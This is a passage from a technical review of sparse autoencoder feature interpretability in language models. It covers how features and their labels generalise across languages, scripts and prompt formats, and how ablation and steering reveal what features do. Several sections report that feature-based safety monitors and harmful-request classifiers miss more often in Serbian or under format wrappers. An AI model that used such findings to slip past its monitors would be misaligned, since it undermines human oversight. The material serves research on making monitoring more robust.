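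The results for romanised text and for Serbian can both be right, because they concern different texts and different features. Both Serbian scripts are in everyday use. Software-romanised Hindi follows conventions that few people use when they type, so a model has probably seen little of it. Romanising a sentence therefore changes its script and also makes it less natural. Removing accents also loses information, such as vowel length.

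The choice of features may matter even more. Suppose a Hindi sentence in native script activates 15 features that respond to its content and five associated with Hindi in that script. Suppose the romanised version activates the same 15 content features but five different language features.

| Features compared | On both | On at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active features | 15 | 25 | 0.60 |
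| Language-associated features only | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Karne compared all active features (first row), while Verma and colleagues compared only features selected for their association with a language (second row). Script is one of the easiest ways to recognise a language, so the language-associated features unsurprisingly depend on it. Verma and colleagues' results are weak evidence about whether a disease feature would fire on romanised Hindi.

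Scripts also diverge inside a model for reasons other than artificial text. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied Hindi and Arabic, which people often type in Latin letters. They trained a classifier at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish the native version of a sentence from the romanised one. Accuracy rose from near chance in early layers to nearly perfect in late ones, and the two versions' activation vectors became less similar. One would expect script to matter most in late layers, because they prepare the next token, which has to be in one script or the other. The study used whole activation vectors, not SAE features, but the later Serbian results show the same change with depth.

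### Three hundred sentences in four forms

The work from which the "diseases and conditions" example comes is a larger version of the Serbian study, and it also tests individual labels. Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, drawn about equally from news, instructional and travel text. Each appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and in three conditions:

- the original translation
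- a paraphrase with the same meaning
- an unrelated sentence of about the same length

The parallel set contains 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Two native speakers per language then checked that each paraphrase had the right meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words.

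Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and used an SAE with 16,384 features at every layer, recording which features were active on the last token. At layer 31, the average text activated about 22. If two texts each activate 22 features and share $s$ of them, their overlap is $s/(44-s)$, which gives a sense of what the average overlaps mean:

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
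|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing only the script had the smallest effect. The texts in the fourth row share only their meaning, but their overlap is still three times that of unrelated sentences. It peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The figure for language comes from two closely related Slavic languages, so comparing Serbian with Korean would probably give a lower one. The order was the same in smaller Gemma models, and the general pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, with lower overlaps (0.48 for script).

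To test individual features, Karne calculated miss rates for those that had fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. Neuronpedia provided labels for these features at four layers, and Claude removed features whose labels describe a language, a script or particular tokens instead of content. These are the miss rates for the rest:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
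|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about 30%, roughly four times the rate for an English paraphrase. The features still responded to the content, since they did not fire on about 95% of unrelated sentences. But a monitor that relied on one of them would miss far more in Serbian than its performance on English suggests.

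Features missed the two Serbian scripts almost equally often at layer 16, but at layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Individual features don't always follow the average. Feature 8424, "diseases and conditions", fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions of a sentence about infectious diseases and dangerous animals but not on the Serbian Latin version, so testing that sentence only in Cyrillic would not have revealed the problem.

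Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of text the model has seen less often. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages in Common Crawl, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. About 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script, according to a 2016 estimate. Miss rates were higher for the rarer forms. However, these figures describe the web, not Gemma's training data, and three languages are too few to rule out other explanations. Smaller models did worse. In a late layer of Gemma-3-1B, features missed 49% of sentences in Serbian Latin and 58% in Cyrillic.

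### What the misses measure

The difference between 7% and 30% partly reflects how Karne selected the features. A feature could be equally sensitive in English, Russian and Serbian, with an 80% chance of firing in each language on any sentence about its concept, independently of the other languages and regardless of paraphrasing. Among sentences on which it fires in both English and Russian, its miss rate would be 0% on the English paraphrase, 0% on the Russian original and 20% in Serbian. Selecting on Serbian and Russian instead would produce the 20% miss rate in English.

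Real features are not this simple, but the effect works in the same direction, so Karne treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds. Selection could also explain some of the growth with depth, if firing depends more on language in later layers. Repeating the analysis with Serbian as one of the selection languages would show how much of the gap remains. The difference between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable, because selection used neither Serbian version and the two languages it used have one script each.

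Reading only the last token also affects the result, because a feature that fires on the Serbian word for "disease" but not at the end of the sentence counts as a miss. The distance to the end differs between versions, since the average original has 26 tokens in English, 40 in Serbian Latin and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts. But that calculation averaged whole feature sets across all layers, so it doesn't rule out an effect on the miss rates at layer 53.

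Karne made this choice because counting a feature as active if it fired anywhere in the text put almost all the overlaps close to 1, even for unrelated sentences. But Neuronpedia's labels describe a feature's strongest activations, which may be elsewhere in the text. For example, a feature may respond to disease words in the middle of a sentence and to something else at the final full stop, and the label will describe only the first.

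A miss also doesn't mean the model has lost the concept. Another feature may have fired instead, perhaps a more general one or one that responds to diseases specifically in Serbian. Absorption can cause this within one language too. Karne didn't examine which features replaced the missing ones, which matters more for understanding what the model represents than for monitoring a single feature.

The labels had little effect on the measurement. Removing the filter for content labels increased the pool at layer 53 from 1,392 pairs of features and sentences to 2,880, but the miss rate for Serbian Latin changed only from 25.6% to 24.3%. The change was larger at layer 16, from 20.8% to 14.4%. Labels from Gemini instead of Claude gave nearly the same ratio between the scripts.

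It also isn't clear that the labels predicted all of these activations. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's top-activating examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the concept it named was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands but missed one Serbian version. Someone who relied on the label wouldn't have expected the feature to fire on that sentence in any language.

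To correct the miss rates for this, one would also need to know how often the labelled concept is present when the feature does fire. If 58% of those sentences contain it too, the rate for Serbian Cyrillic at layer 53 remains 34.6%. If 90% do, the miss rate among sentences that contain the concept is

$$\frac{0.346 \times 0.58}{0.346 \times 0.58 + 0.654 \times 0.90} \approx 25\%.$$

The hand check was small, and Karne did it alone, knowing which script each feature had missed, so even the 58% is uncertain.

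The study therefore measures features more directly than labels, since it shows how often a feature that responds to a sentence in English and Russian also responds to it in Serbian. A direct test of a label would select sentences that contain the labelled concept, whether or not the feature fires on them in English, and then measure sensitivity separately in each language. Still, Karne's result is a good reason not to assume that a label based mainly on English text will hold in Serbian.

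### How many sentences a language check needs

Someone with a particular feature in mind might translate a handful of prompts and see whether it fires. This will catch a feature that never works in Serbian, but not one that works most of the time. If a feature misses 30% of cases, the probability that it fires on all of five independent prompts is

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17,$$

or about one in six. A feature that misses only 7% passes about 70% of the time, so it fails at least one prompt nearly a third of the time. Five successes out of five are compatible with any true miss rate up to about 45%, using a 95% confidence limit. Thirty out of thirty would bring that limit down to about 10%.

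Comparing two languages requires more sentences, because both miss rates are uncertain. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true miss rates and $\bar p$ their average. The approximate number of independent sentences needed in each language is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The value 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For miss rates of 7% and 30%,

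$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 \times 0.549 + 0.84 \times 0.525)^2}{0.23^2} \approx \frac{2.30}{0.053} \approx 44.$$

Smaller differences need far more, because the difference is squared in the denominator:

| Miss rates | Similar to Karne's layer-53 rates for | Sentences per language or script |
|---|---|---|
| 7% and 30% | English paraphrase and Serbian average | about 45 |
| 7% and 15% | English paraphrase and Russian | about 240 |
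| 26% and 35% | Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | about 400 |

These numbers assume different, unrelated sentences in each language. With parallel text, the researcher tests the same sentences in both, and usually needs fewer. Some sentences are hard for a feature in any script, perhaps because they mention the concept only in passing, and a feature that misses such a sentence in Latin will probably miss it in Cyrillic too. Suppose 100 Serbian sentences give these results:

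| | Fires on Cyrillic | Misses Cyrillic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on Latin | 59 | 15 | 74 |
| Misses Latin | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The 79 sentences with the same result in both scripts say nothing about which script is harder. The comparison depends on the other 21, of which 15 are misses only in Cyrillic and six are misses only in Latin. If $b$ and $c$ are these two shares, 0.15 and 0.06, the number of sentences needed is

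$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2} \approx 200.$$

So 200 sentences, each in both scripts, can replace about 400 sentences in one script and another 400 in the other. The reduction depends on how closely the results in the two scripts match. If the feature were no more likely to fail to activate on a sentence in one script when it had failed on that sentence in the other, the researcher would need about 400 pairs.

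Karne's 300 sentences are enough to draw conclusions about features on average, since each sentence tests many of them, but not about any single feature. At layer 53, the 1,392 pairs come from 555 features, or about 2.5 sentences each. Feature 8424's miss on a Serbian Latin sentence is a single observation and doesn't show that the feature is generally worse in Latin script.

The sentences also have to be independent. If 45 sentences are made from nine templates, with five diseases in each, they provide less evidence than 45 independent sentences, because a feature that misses one sentence from a template will tend to miss the others. If the correlation between results within a template is 0.5, the usual correction divides the sample size by $1 + (5-1) \times 0.5 = 3$, leaving the equivalent of 15 independent sentences.

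Serbian sentences about disease can't show whether a feature responds to disease or to Serbian, because a feature that fires on all Serbian text would fire on every one of them. The Chinese feature that Deng and colleagues found would likewise fire on every disease prompt in Chinese. The researcher also needs Serbian sentences about other subjects, similar in length and style, to check whether the feature fires on them too.

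## The same request in a different format or context

Changing a text's format can leave every word in place, unlike translation, which replaces nearly all of its tokens. Many features still respond differently to the new format. For example, a feature labelled "diseases and conditions" might fire on a plain English sentence but not on the same sentence inside a JSON file, even though the label doesn't mention file type.

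### What counts as a change of format

A format change alters how a text presents a request without altering what it asks for. The request "Name two symptoms of malaria." could take any of these forms:

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Markup | `**Name two symptoms of malaria.**` |
| JSON | `{"request": "Name two symptoms of malaria."}` |
| Table | The request fills one cell of a table |
| Code comment | `# Name two symptoms of malaria.` |
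| Capitals | NAME TWO SYMPTOMS OF MALARIA. |
| Punctuation | Name two symptoms, of malaria |
| Chat template | Markers show where the user's turn begins and ends |
| Wrapped instruction | Please answer the following request: Name two symptoms of malaria. |

Unlike a change of format, added context brings in new content. If the text begins with "The clinic closes at noon", a feature for opening hours should fire too, but the disease feature should still fire on "malaria" if its label is right. Some wrappers also add content. For example, "Answer as a doctor would" adds medical content, so it is a poor choice for testing a disease feature.

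### Effects on the model's answers

Researchers studied how prompt format affects a model's answers before they studied how it affects the model's features. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that formatting choices such as separators, capitalization and spacing could shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

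Format affects more recent models less, but it still affects them. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type of change. Typos and spacing errors inside the text lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5. Padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or blank lines lowered it by 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for GPT-5, compared with 21.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have successors, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

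Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions in 12 templates. With a rigid scoring rule, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on one science test had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. This is consistent with the results for typos, because the templates varied only the instructions and the answer format. Some sensitivity remained even with better scoring. In a sample of answers that people graded by hand, 27% of questions had a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others.

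### Six transformations of 1,000 prompts

Different features can fire on two versions of a request even when the model gives the same answer to both. Mei and Ma measured the features directly, using 1,000 short English prompts that GPT-5.4 had written on 12 kinds of content. One prompt was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They changed each prompt in six ways.

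| Transformation | Change to this prompt |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Adds "The office window was closed before lunch." at the start |
| Distractor context | Adds an instruction to ignore a note about bicycles |
| Metalinguistic wrapper | Adds "Restate and answer this same request:" |
| Format wrapper | Adds "Prompt:" |
| Punctuation noise | Adds a comma after "tickets" |
| Word substitution | Replaces "Maya" with "Olivia" |

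The stronger format wrappers nest the prompt inside several labelled fields. The study doesn't describe tests with code comments, capitals or chat templates. Word substitution changes the content slightly, as well as the presentation.

The researchers ran every version through 27 SAEs from eight models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. They read the activations at the last token of a phrase that all versions of a prompt share, to avoid comparing the end of a sentence with the end of a wrapper.

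### The redistribution sensitivity score

A wrapper might raise a feature's activation in one version and lower it in the next. Mei and Ma devised the *redistribution sensitivity score* (RSS) to find the features that change consistently. They calculate it for one SAE, one prompt and one type of transformation at a time.

1. For each feature $f$, subtract its activation on the original prompt $x_0$ from its activation on each variant $x_v$, and average the absolute sizes of the changes over the $n$ variants:

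$$\delta_{v,f} = a_f(x_v) - a_f(x_0), \qquad h_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_v |\delta_{v,f}|.$$

2. Take the 400 features with the largest $h_f$.
3. Keep a feature only if its activation changed in at least 80% of the variants. Any change larger than 0.00001 counts.
4. Of those, keep a feature only if at least 80% of its changes go in the same direction.
5. From what remains, select up to 20 features with the largest $h_f$. Their average $h_f$ is the overall response, called MeanRSS.

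Suppose a prompt has five variants, each with a different wrapper, and four features change as follows:

| Feature | Changes in the five variants | Average size | Share that changed | Share in main direction | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +2, +4, +2, −1 | 2.4 | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| B | +9, −8, +7, −9, +8 | 8.2 | 100% | 60% | No |
| C | 0, 0, +12, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 20% | 100% | No |
| D | −1, −1, 0, −2, −1 | 1.0 | 80% | 100% | Yes |

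Feature B changes most, but the direction of the change depends on the wrapper. Feature C responds to only one wrapper. Selecting by score gives features A and D, and MeanRSS is (2.4 + 1.0)/2 = 1.7.

For each transformation, the main experiment used 15 variants of each prompt, three from each of five rules. The average change under each rule took the place of one column of changes in the example.

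A selected feature has not necessarily stopped firing. If the disease feature's activation falls from 6 to 4 in every wrapper, the score will select it, but the label's prediction still holds. For testing labels, it is more useful to know how many of the features active on the original became inactive. The supplement to the paper reports this too:

| Transformation | Relative MeanRSS | Jaccard overlap with original | Active features that became inactive |
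|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | 1.47 | 0.38 | 47% |
| Distractor context | 1.34 | 0.36 | 49% |
| Metalinguistic wrapper | 1.20 | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format wrapper | 1.16 | 0.38 | 48% |
| Punctuation noise | 0.53 | 0.69 | 19% |
| Word substitution | 0.31 | 0.78 | 13% |

Relative MeanRSS is scaled so that the six transformations average 1 within each SAE. The four context and wrapper transformations had a higher average than the two local edits in all 27 SAEs. For 997 of the 1,000 prompts, each of the four also scored higher than both local edits.

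Nearly half of the active features became inactive when a wrapper surrounded the prompt, even though the words and the examined token stayed the same. Many of these features may describe syntax, or the fact that a sentence opens the text. A label for such a feature would correctly predict the change, so the fraction of features that became inactive is not a miss rate for labels.

The comparison also doesn't control for the size of the change. A wrapper can add dozens of tokens, while a punctuation edit may add one comma. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a comma after the target token can't affect it, but text placed before the prompt always can. The results show that typical wrappers affect features more than typical small edits do, but not that a wrapper has more effect than an edit that adds the same number of tokens.

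### Do the same features respond to new variants?

To guard against chance results, Mei and Ma selected features on some variants and checked them on others. The selected features changed in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random sets of the same size drawn from the same 400 candidates. The high figure for random sets suggests that much of the response to a wrapper is systematic, and that the score identifies the most reliable part of it.

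Those new variants came from the same five rules as the variants used for selection. In a harder test, the researchers selected features using four of the rules, then applied the fifth. When selection required a response to all four rules, the features changed in the expected direction 89.4% of the time. This test is the better guide to how features will respond to an untried wrapper.

Different transformations also affected some of the same features. The Jaccard overlap between the features selected for each pair of the six transformations averaged 0.354, or about ten shared features between two sets of 20. Some features may therefore respond to almost any change to the text, while others may respond to a particular kind.

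### Effects on a safety classifier

To see whether these changes matter for a practical use of features, the researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful requests. They used 1,800 prompts, half of them harmful, and the SAE features of one layer in Gemma-3-4B and one in Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier is a *linear readout*, which multiplies every (scaled) feature activation $\tilde a_f$ by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

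$$z(x) = b + \sum_f w_f\,\tilde a_f(x).$$

The classifier labels a request harmful if the score $z$ is above a threshold. It was trained only on the original prompts, and its weights and threshold then stayed fixed. The change in score between an original and a variant is therefore the sum of each feature's change in scaled activation multiplied by its weight. For example, if a feature has a weight of 0.5 and its scaled activation falls from 6 to 4, that change lowers the score by 1.

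The classifiers still ranked harmful requests above benign ones fairly well, with an ROC-AUC above 0.90 under every transformation, but 4.2% to 9.5% of their decisions changed, depending on the model and the transformation. For Gemma, both benign and harmful prompts scored closer to "harmful" with context or wrappers than with local edits. Shifting both groups in the same direction barely changes the ranking but moves some prompts across a fixed threshold. A monitor could therefore have a high ROC-AUC in every format and still need a different threshold for each.

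Large changes in features did not reliably produce wrong decisions. In Llama, format wrappers moved features nearly twice as much as punctuation, but changed 6.9% of decisions, compared with 7.1% for punctuation. A change in a feature alters the classifier's decision only if the feature has a substantial weight, other changes don't cancel it, and the original score was close enough to the threshold.

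The features that RSS selected accounted for much of the effect. It selected about 20 per case, out of 415 features with a non-zero weight in the Gemma classifier and 862 in the Llama one. Resetting the selected features to their original values in the classifier's input eliminated 72% of the errors on transformed prompts. Random sets of the same size explained almost none of the changes in score.

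These figures describe the classifier, which is not part of the language model. The classifier can give weight to a feature that the model does not use, and resetting a feature in the classifier's input does not change the model's activity or answers. The test shows that a feature-based monitor can fail when the format changes. Testing whether the model itself treats the request differently requires intervening while the model runs.

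### Repeating the question

A change that adds no new words to a prompt can still affect features consistently. In *Toward Efficient Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Steering for Improved In-Context Learning*, Cho and Hockenmaier (2025) compared prompts that state a question once with prompts that state it twice. Repeating the question tends to improve a model's answers slightly. For each feature active in at least 30% of examples, they calculated how often its activation at the last token was higher in the repeated version and how often it was lower.

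When Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B sorted news stories by topic, some features in each model rose in nearly every example and others fell in nearly every one. The comparison used 100 examples for each of four topics. Chance can't plausibly explain the result, because a feature equally likely to rise or fall would almost never rise in all 400.

The content was the same in both versions, so a label based only on content would not predict these changes. Cho and Hockenmaier used the features to steer the models and did not examine the feature labels. Some of the features may respond to repetition itself, and a good label for those would include repetition.

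### Four explanations for a changed activation

Suppose the disease feature activates at 6 on a plain sentence about malaria and at 3 on the same sentence in JSON. Only some of the possible causes of this drop would be evidence against the label.

The feature may partly encode the format. To test this, a researcher can put sentences about other subjects into the same JSON wrapper. Two possible sets of activations show what to look for:

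| | Disease, plain | Disease, JSON | Other subject, plain | Other subject, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature also responds to JSON | 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| JSON weakens the response to disease | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the label should mention JSON. The second row is harder to interpret, because an activation can't fall below zero. JSON may lower the feature's score on every subject, but the drop would be visible only where the feature was already active. The encoder's scores before the threshold would show whether this happens.

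Another possibility is that the researcher read a different token. If they read the last token each time, they compare the full stop in the plain sentence with the closing bracket in the JSON version. Reading the same word in both versions, as Mei and Ma did, avoids this problem for most wrappers. It doesn't work for capitals, because a model may split "MALARIA" into different tokens from "malaria", so it is fairer to compare the maximum activation over all the word's tokens. Researchers can check that they have matched the tokens correctly by adding text only after the sentence. Activations on the earlier tokens don't depend on later text, so they should stay the same, and any sizeable change suggests a matching mistake.

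The surrounding text may also have altered what the model represents at that word. Because of attention, "malaria" after a line of code may produce a different vector from "malaria" at the start of a sentence. Mei and Ma tested this in Pythia-70M, a very small model, by blocking attention to the added text. The response to irrelevant context fell to 5.5% of its original size, and the response to distractor context to 9.6%, so almost all of the change came through attention to the added words and little came from the shift in the token's position. The pattern across transformations also held when they added the special token that marks the start of a text. However, wrappers had much less effect on Pythia than added sentences did, so the result may not apply to wrappers in larger models.

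We can't tell by blocking attention whether a feature encodes JSON or only responds more weakly to JSON about diseases. Information about the JSON wrapper reaches the word "malaria" only through attention, so blocking it would remove both effects. Sentences about other subjects are still needed to tell the two apart.

Finally, the SAE may have seen little text in that format during training. The model could still represent the disease while the SAE assigns that part of its activity to other features or leaves it out of the reconstruction. One control is to compare the reconstruction error on plain and JSON versions. Another is to train a simple disease classifier on the model's raw activations for plain text, then apply it to the JSON versions. If the classifier still detects the disease but the feature doesn't fire, the problem is more likely in the SAE. Training a second SAE on more JSON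 would test this explanation directly, but would take much more compute.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that standard SAE training encourages shortcuts that generalise poorly, and its modified training method made features more useful for classification. However, the shortcut explanation is a hypothesis about SAEs in general and isn't specific to rare formats.

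### Testing a label across formats

None of this work tests labels. Mei and Ma never compare a feature's response with its label, so we can't tell from their results how many features became inactive when their labels implied they would stay active. A limited search in October 2026 found no other study that tests SAE labels across formats, though one may exist.

A test across formats could follow the same design as the language test, with sentences reformatted instead of translated. It would need sentences that contain the labelled concept, whether or not the feature fires on them in plain text, and sentences about other subjects in the same formats. A plain paraphrase of each sentence would again be the baseline.

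Testing a label on many sentences in a few formats would also be better than testing it on one sentence in many formats. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variability in models' results on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with another. If features behave similarly, ten disease sentences in three formats each will test a label better than a single sentence in thirty formats.

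## Interventions and weights: what a feature does to the output

A feature can fire on every disease sentence, in any language or format, and still have no effect on what the model writes, because later layers may not use its direction. It may also have an effect that has little to do with its label. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature in a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". When they strengthened it, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". The label "primary" correctly predicts when this feature fires, but not the effect of strengthening it.

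To find out how a feature affects the output, researchers change its activation while the model runs, or work out the effect from the feature's direction and the model's weights.

### Removing and adding a feature

*Ablation* removes a feature's contribution from the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

In the earlier example, the disease feature had an activation of 6.0 on the token "malaria", so ablation subtracts 6.0 times the disease direction. The later layers then run on the altered vector. A test has four steps:

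1. Choose a text on which the feature fires, and decide what the label predicts. After "The main symptom of malaria is", removing a disease feature should make "fever" less likely.
2. Run the model normally and record the probabilities of the next token.
3. Run it again without the feature's contribution.
4. Repeat with a control feature that contributes a vector of similar length on the same token, to see whether any change of that size would have had the same effect.

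*Steering* adds a multiple of the decoder direction, whether or not the feature is active:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. A variant called clamping holds the feature's activation at a chosen value $c$ by adding $(c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Clamping the disease feature at 60 on "malaria" would add 54 times the feature's direction.

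Both methods should leave the rest of $\mathbf{x}$ unchanged. Replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with an edited SAE reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which can itself change the output. Editing $\mathbf{x}$ directly, as in the formulas above, avoids this.

A feature may have a function even if ablating it has no effect, because similar features may do the same job. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found signs of this when steering with groups of 100 features. They ranked features by how differently each behaved on examples with and without the desired behaviour, then kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these mixed groups steered better than the top 100. Including features with directions close to those of the top-ranked ones improved the success rate in all 24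 comparisons, though usually by only one or two percentage points. A researcher who ablates a disease feature should therefore try ablating its nearest neighbours with it.

### Following a feature through the weights

The list of promoted tokens in a feature browser comes from multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) extended this approach to other parts of the model. Their method needs no example texts or labelling model.

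They first checked whether each feature's ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and in meaning, and whether its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passed all three checks promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On average, 26% of the features in each layer of Gemma-2-9B passed, though this ranged from 50% with lenient cutoffs to 10% with strict ones.

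In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed in the first layers, but over half did in the last. The pattern reversed when Liu and Deng compared the encoder weights with the vectors for input tokens. Many early features recognise particular words, while many late features promote particular words, so a label based on promoted tokens will tend to work better for late features.

Liu and Deng then used ablation to check the predictions. They ran the model on each feature's top-activating text, removed the feature where it fired most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of its most promoted token. The control was a feature that fired at the same position, had a direction of similar length and promoted no coherent group of tokens. At layer 25 of Gemma-2-9B, the median change was 1.23 for the tested features and 0.05 for the controls. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 1.23 cuts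 a token's odds by about 71%, and a fall of 0.05 by about 5%. Across 16 layers of the two models, the tested feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

Some of this difference may come from the choice of text, because each tested feature was at its peak, while its control only had to be active. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the two directions, but ablation subtracts the direction multiplied by the activation, so it may have removed a much larger vector for the tested feature. They also measured the effect on each tested feature's best example, where it is probably larger than on ordinary text.

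A feature can also affect the output without promoting any recognisable words, by changing where the model looks. An attention layer has several *heads*. In each head, every token gets a query, which determines what it looks for, and a key, which determines which queries it attracts. Setting aside a normalisation step, feature $i$ adds $\mathbf{q}_i = W_Q\mathbf{d}_i$ to the query and feature $j$ adds $\mathbf{k}_j = W_K\mathbf{d}_j$ to the key, for each unit of activation. The attention score between them is

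$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A high score means that a token with feature $i$ will tend to draw information from an earlier token with feature $j$.

Liu and Deng looked for features that focus on a few others in this way, or that attract strong attention from several. Removing a feature of the first kind changed the attention pattern at its position by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a control, depending on the layer and model. For the second kind, the ratio was 9 to 37. The controls had the same weakness as before, but it is unlikely to explain the largest ratios.

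A disease feature could help the model link a later word such as "it" to the disease it refers to, without ever making any disease word more likely. Its label would correctly describe when the feature fires, but neither example texts nor promoted tokens would show its function.

### Labels based on inputs and outputs

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to label a feature. The first used the feature's top-activating examples, as most automatic labels do. The second used the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses. For the third, they clamped the feature to a high value on 32 short random texts and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels from each kind of evidence.

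Each label was tested in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five texts that, according to the label, should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This is lenient, since a disease feature that fired on only one of the five disease texts and on none of the non-disease texts would pass.

In the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random ones, starting from openings such as "I think". This produced three sets of 12 texts. The label passed if GPT-4o mini could use it to pick out the set produced with the labelled feature. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the steering strength so that each feature changed the next-token probabilities by a similar amount.

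Labels based on examples did better than labels based on outputs on the input test, but worse on the output test. For features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, 49% of the example-based labels passed the output test, compared with 57% of those based on promoted tokens. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised only about 24% and 35% of the sets, respectively. So most labels of either kind were little help in predicting the effects of steering.

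Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best. For Gemma-2-2B, combined labels passed both tests 6 to 10 percentage points more often than labels from the best single method. For example, one feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these clues suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input-based and output-based labels of 100 features for which both labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output-based label was a broader version of the input-based one. In another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear connection.

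Output-based labels can also help find text that activates a feature. The researchers took 1,850 features that had never fired on Neuronpedia's text collection and ran prompts based on what each feature promotes or suppresses. This activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. A single token after the beginning-of-text marker was usually enough. The result confirms that a feature can look dead because the collection lacks the right text, though a comparison with random tokens would be needed to show how much the labels contributed.

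Paulo and colleagues had already proposed a score for labels of this kind. In *intervention scoring*, a researcher steers the model with a feature and measures how much better the label fits the resulting text than text from the unmodified model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that several input-based scores correlated negatively with this one. Arad and colleagues describe the correlation as weak, so a high detection score is very little evidence, either way, of how well a feature will steer.

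### Choosing features that steer

Arad and colleagues wanted a quick way to find features that steer well. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most.

The *input score* is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that also appear among those 20. The feature for "primary" scored 0.82.

The *output score* measures whether strengthening the feature really promotes those tokens. The researchers ran the model on "In my experience," and added the feature at ten times the highest activation of any feature. They took the promoted token $t$ that now ranked highest and calculated

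$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{rank of } t}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times P(t),$$

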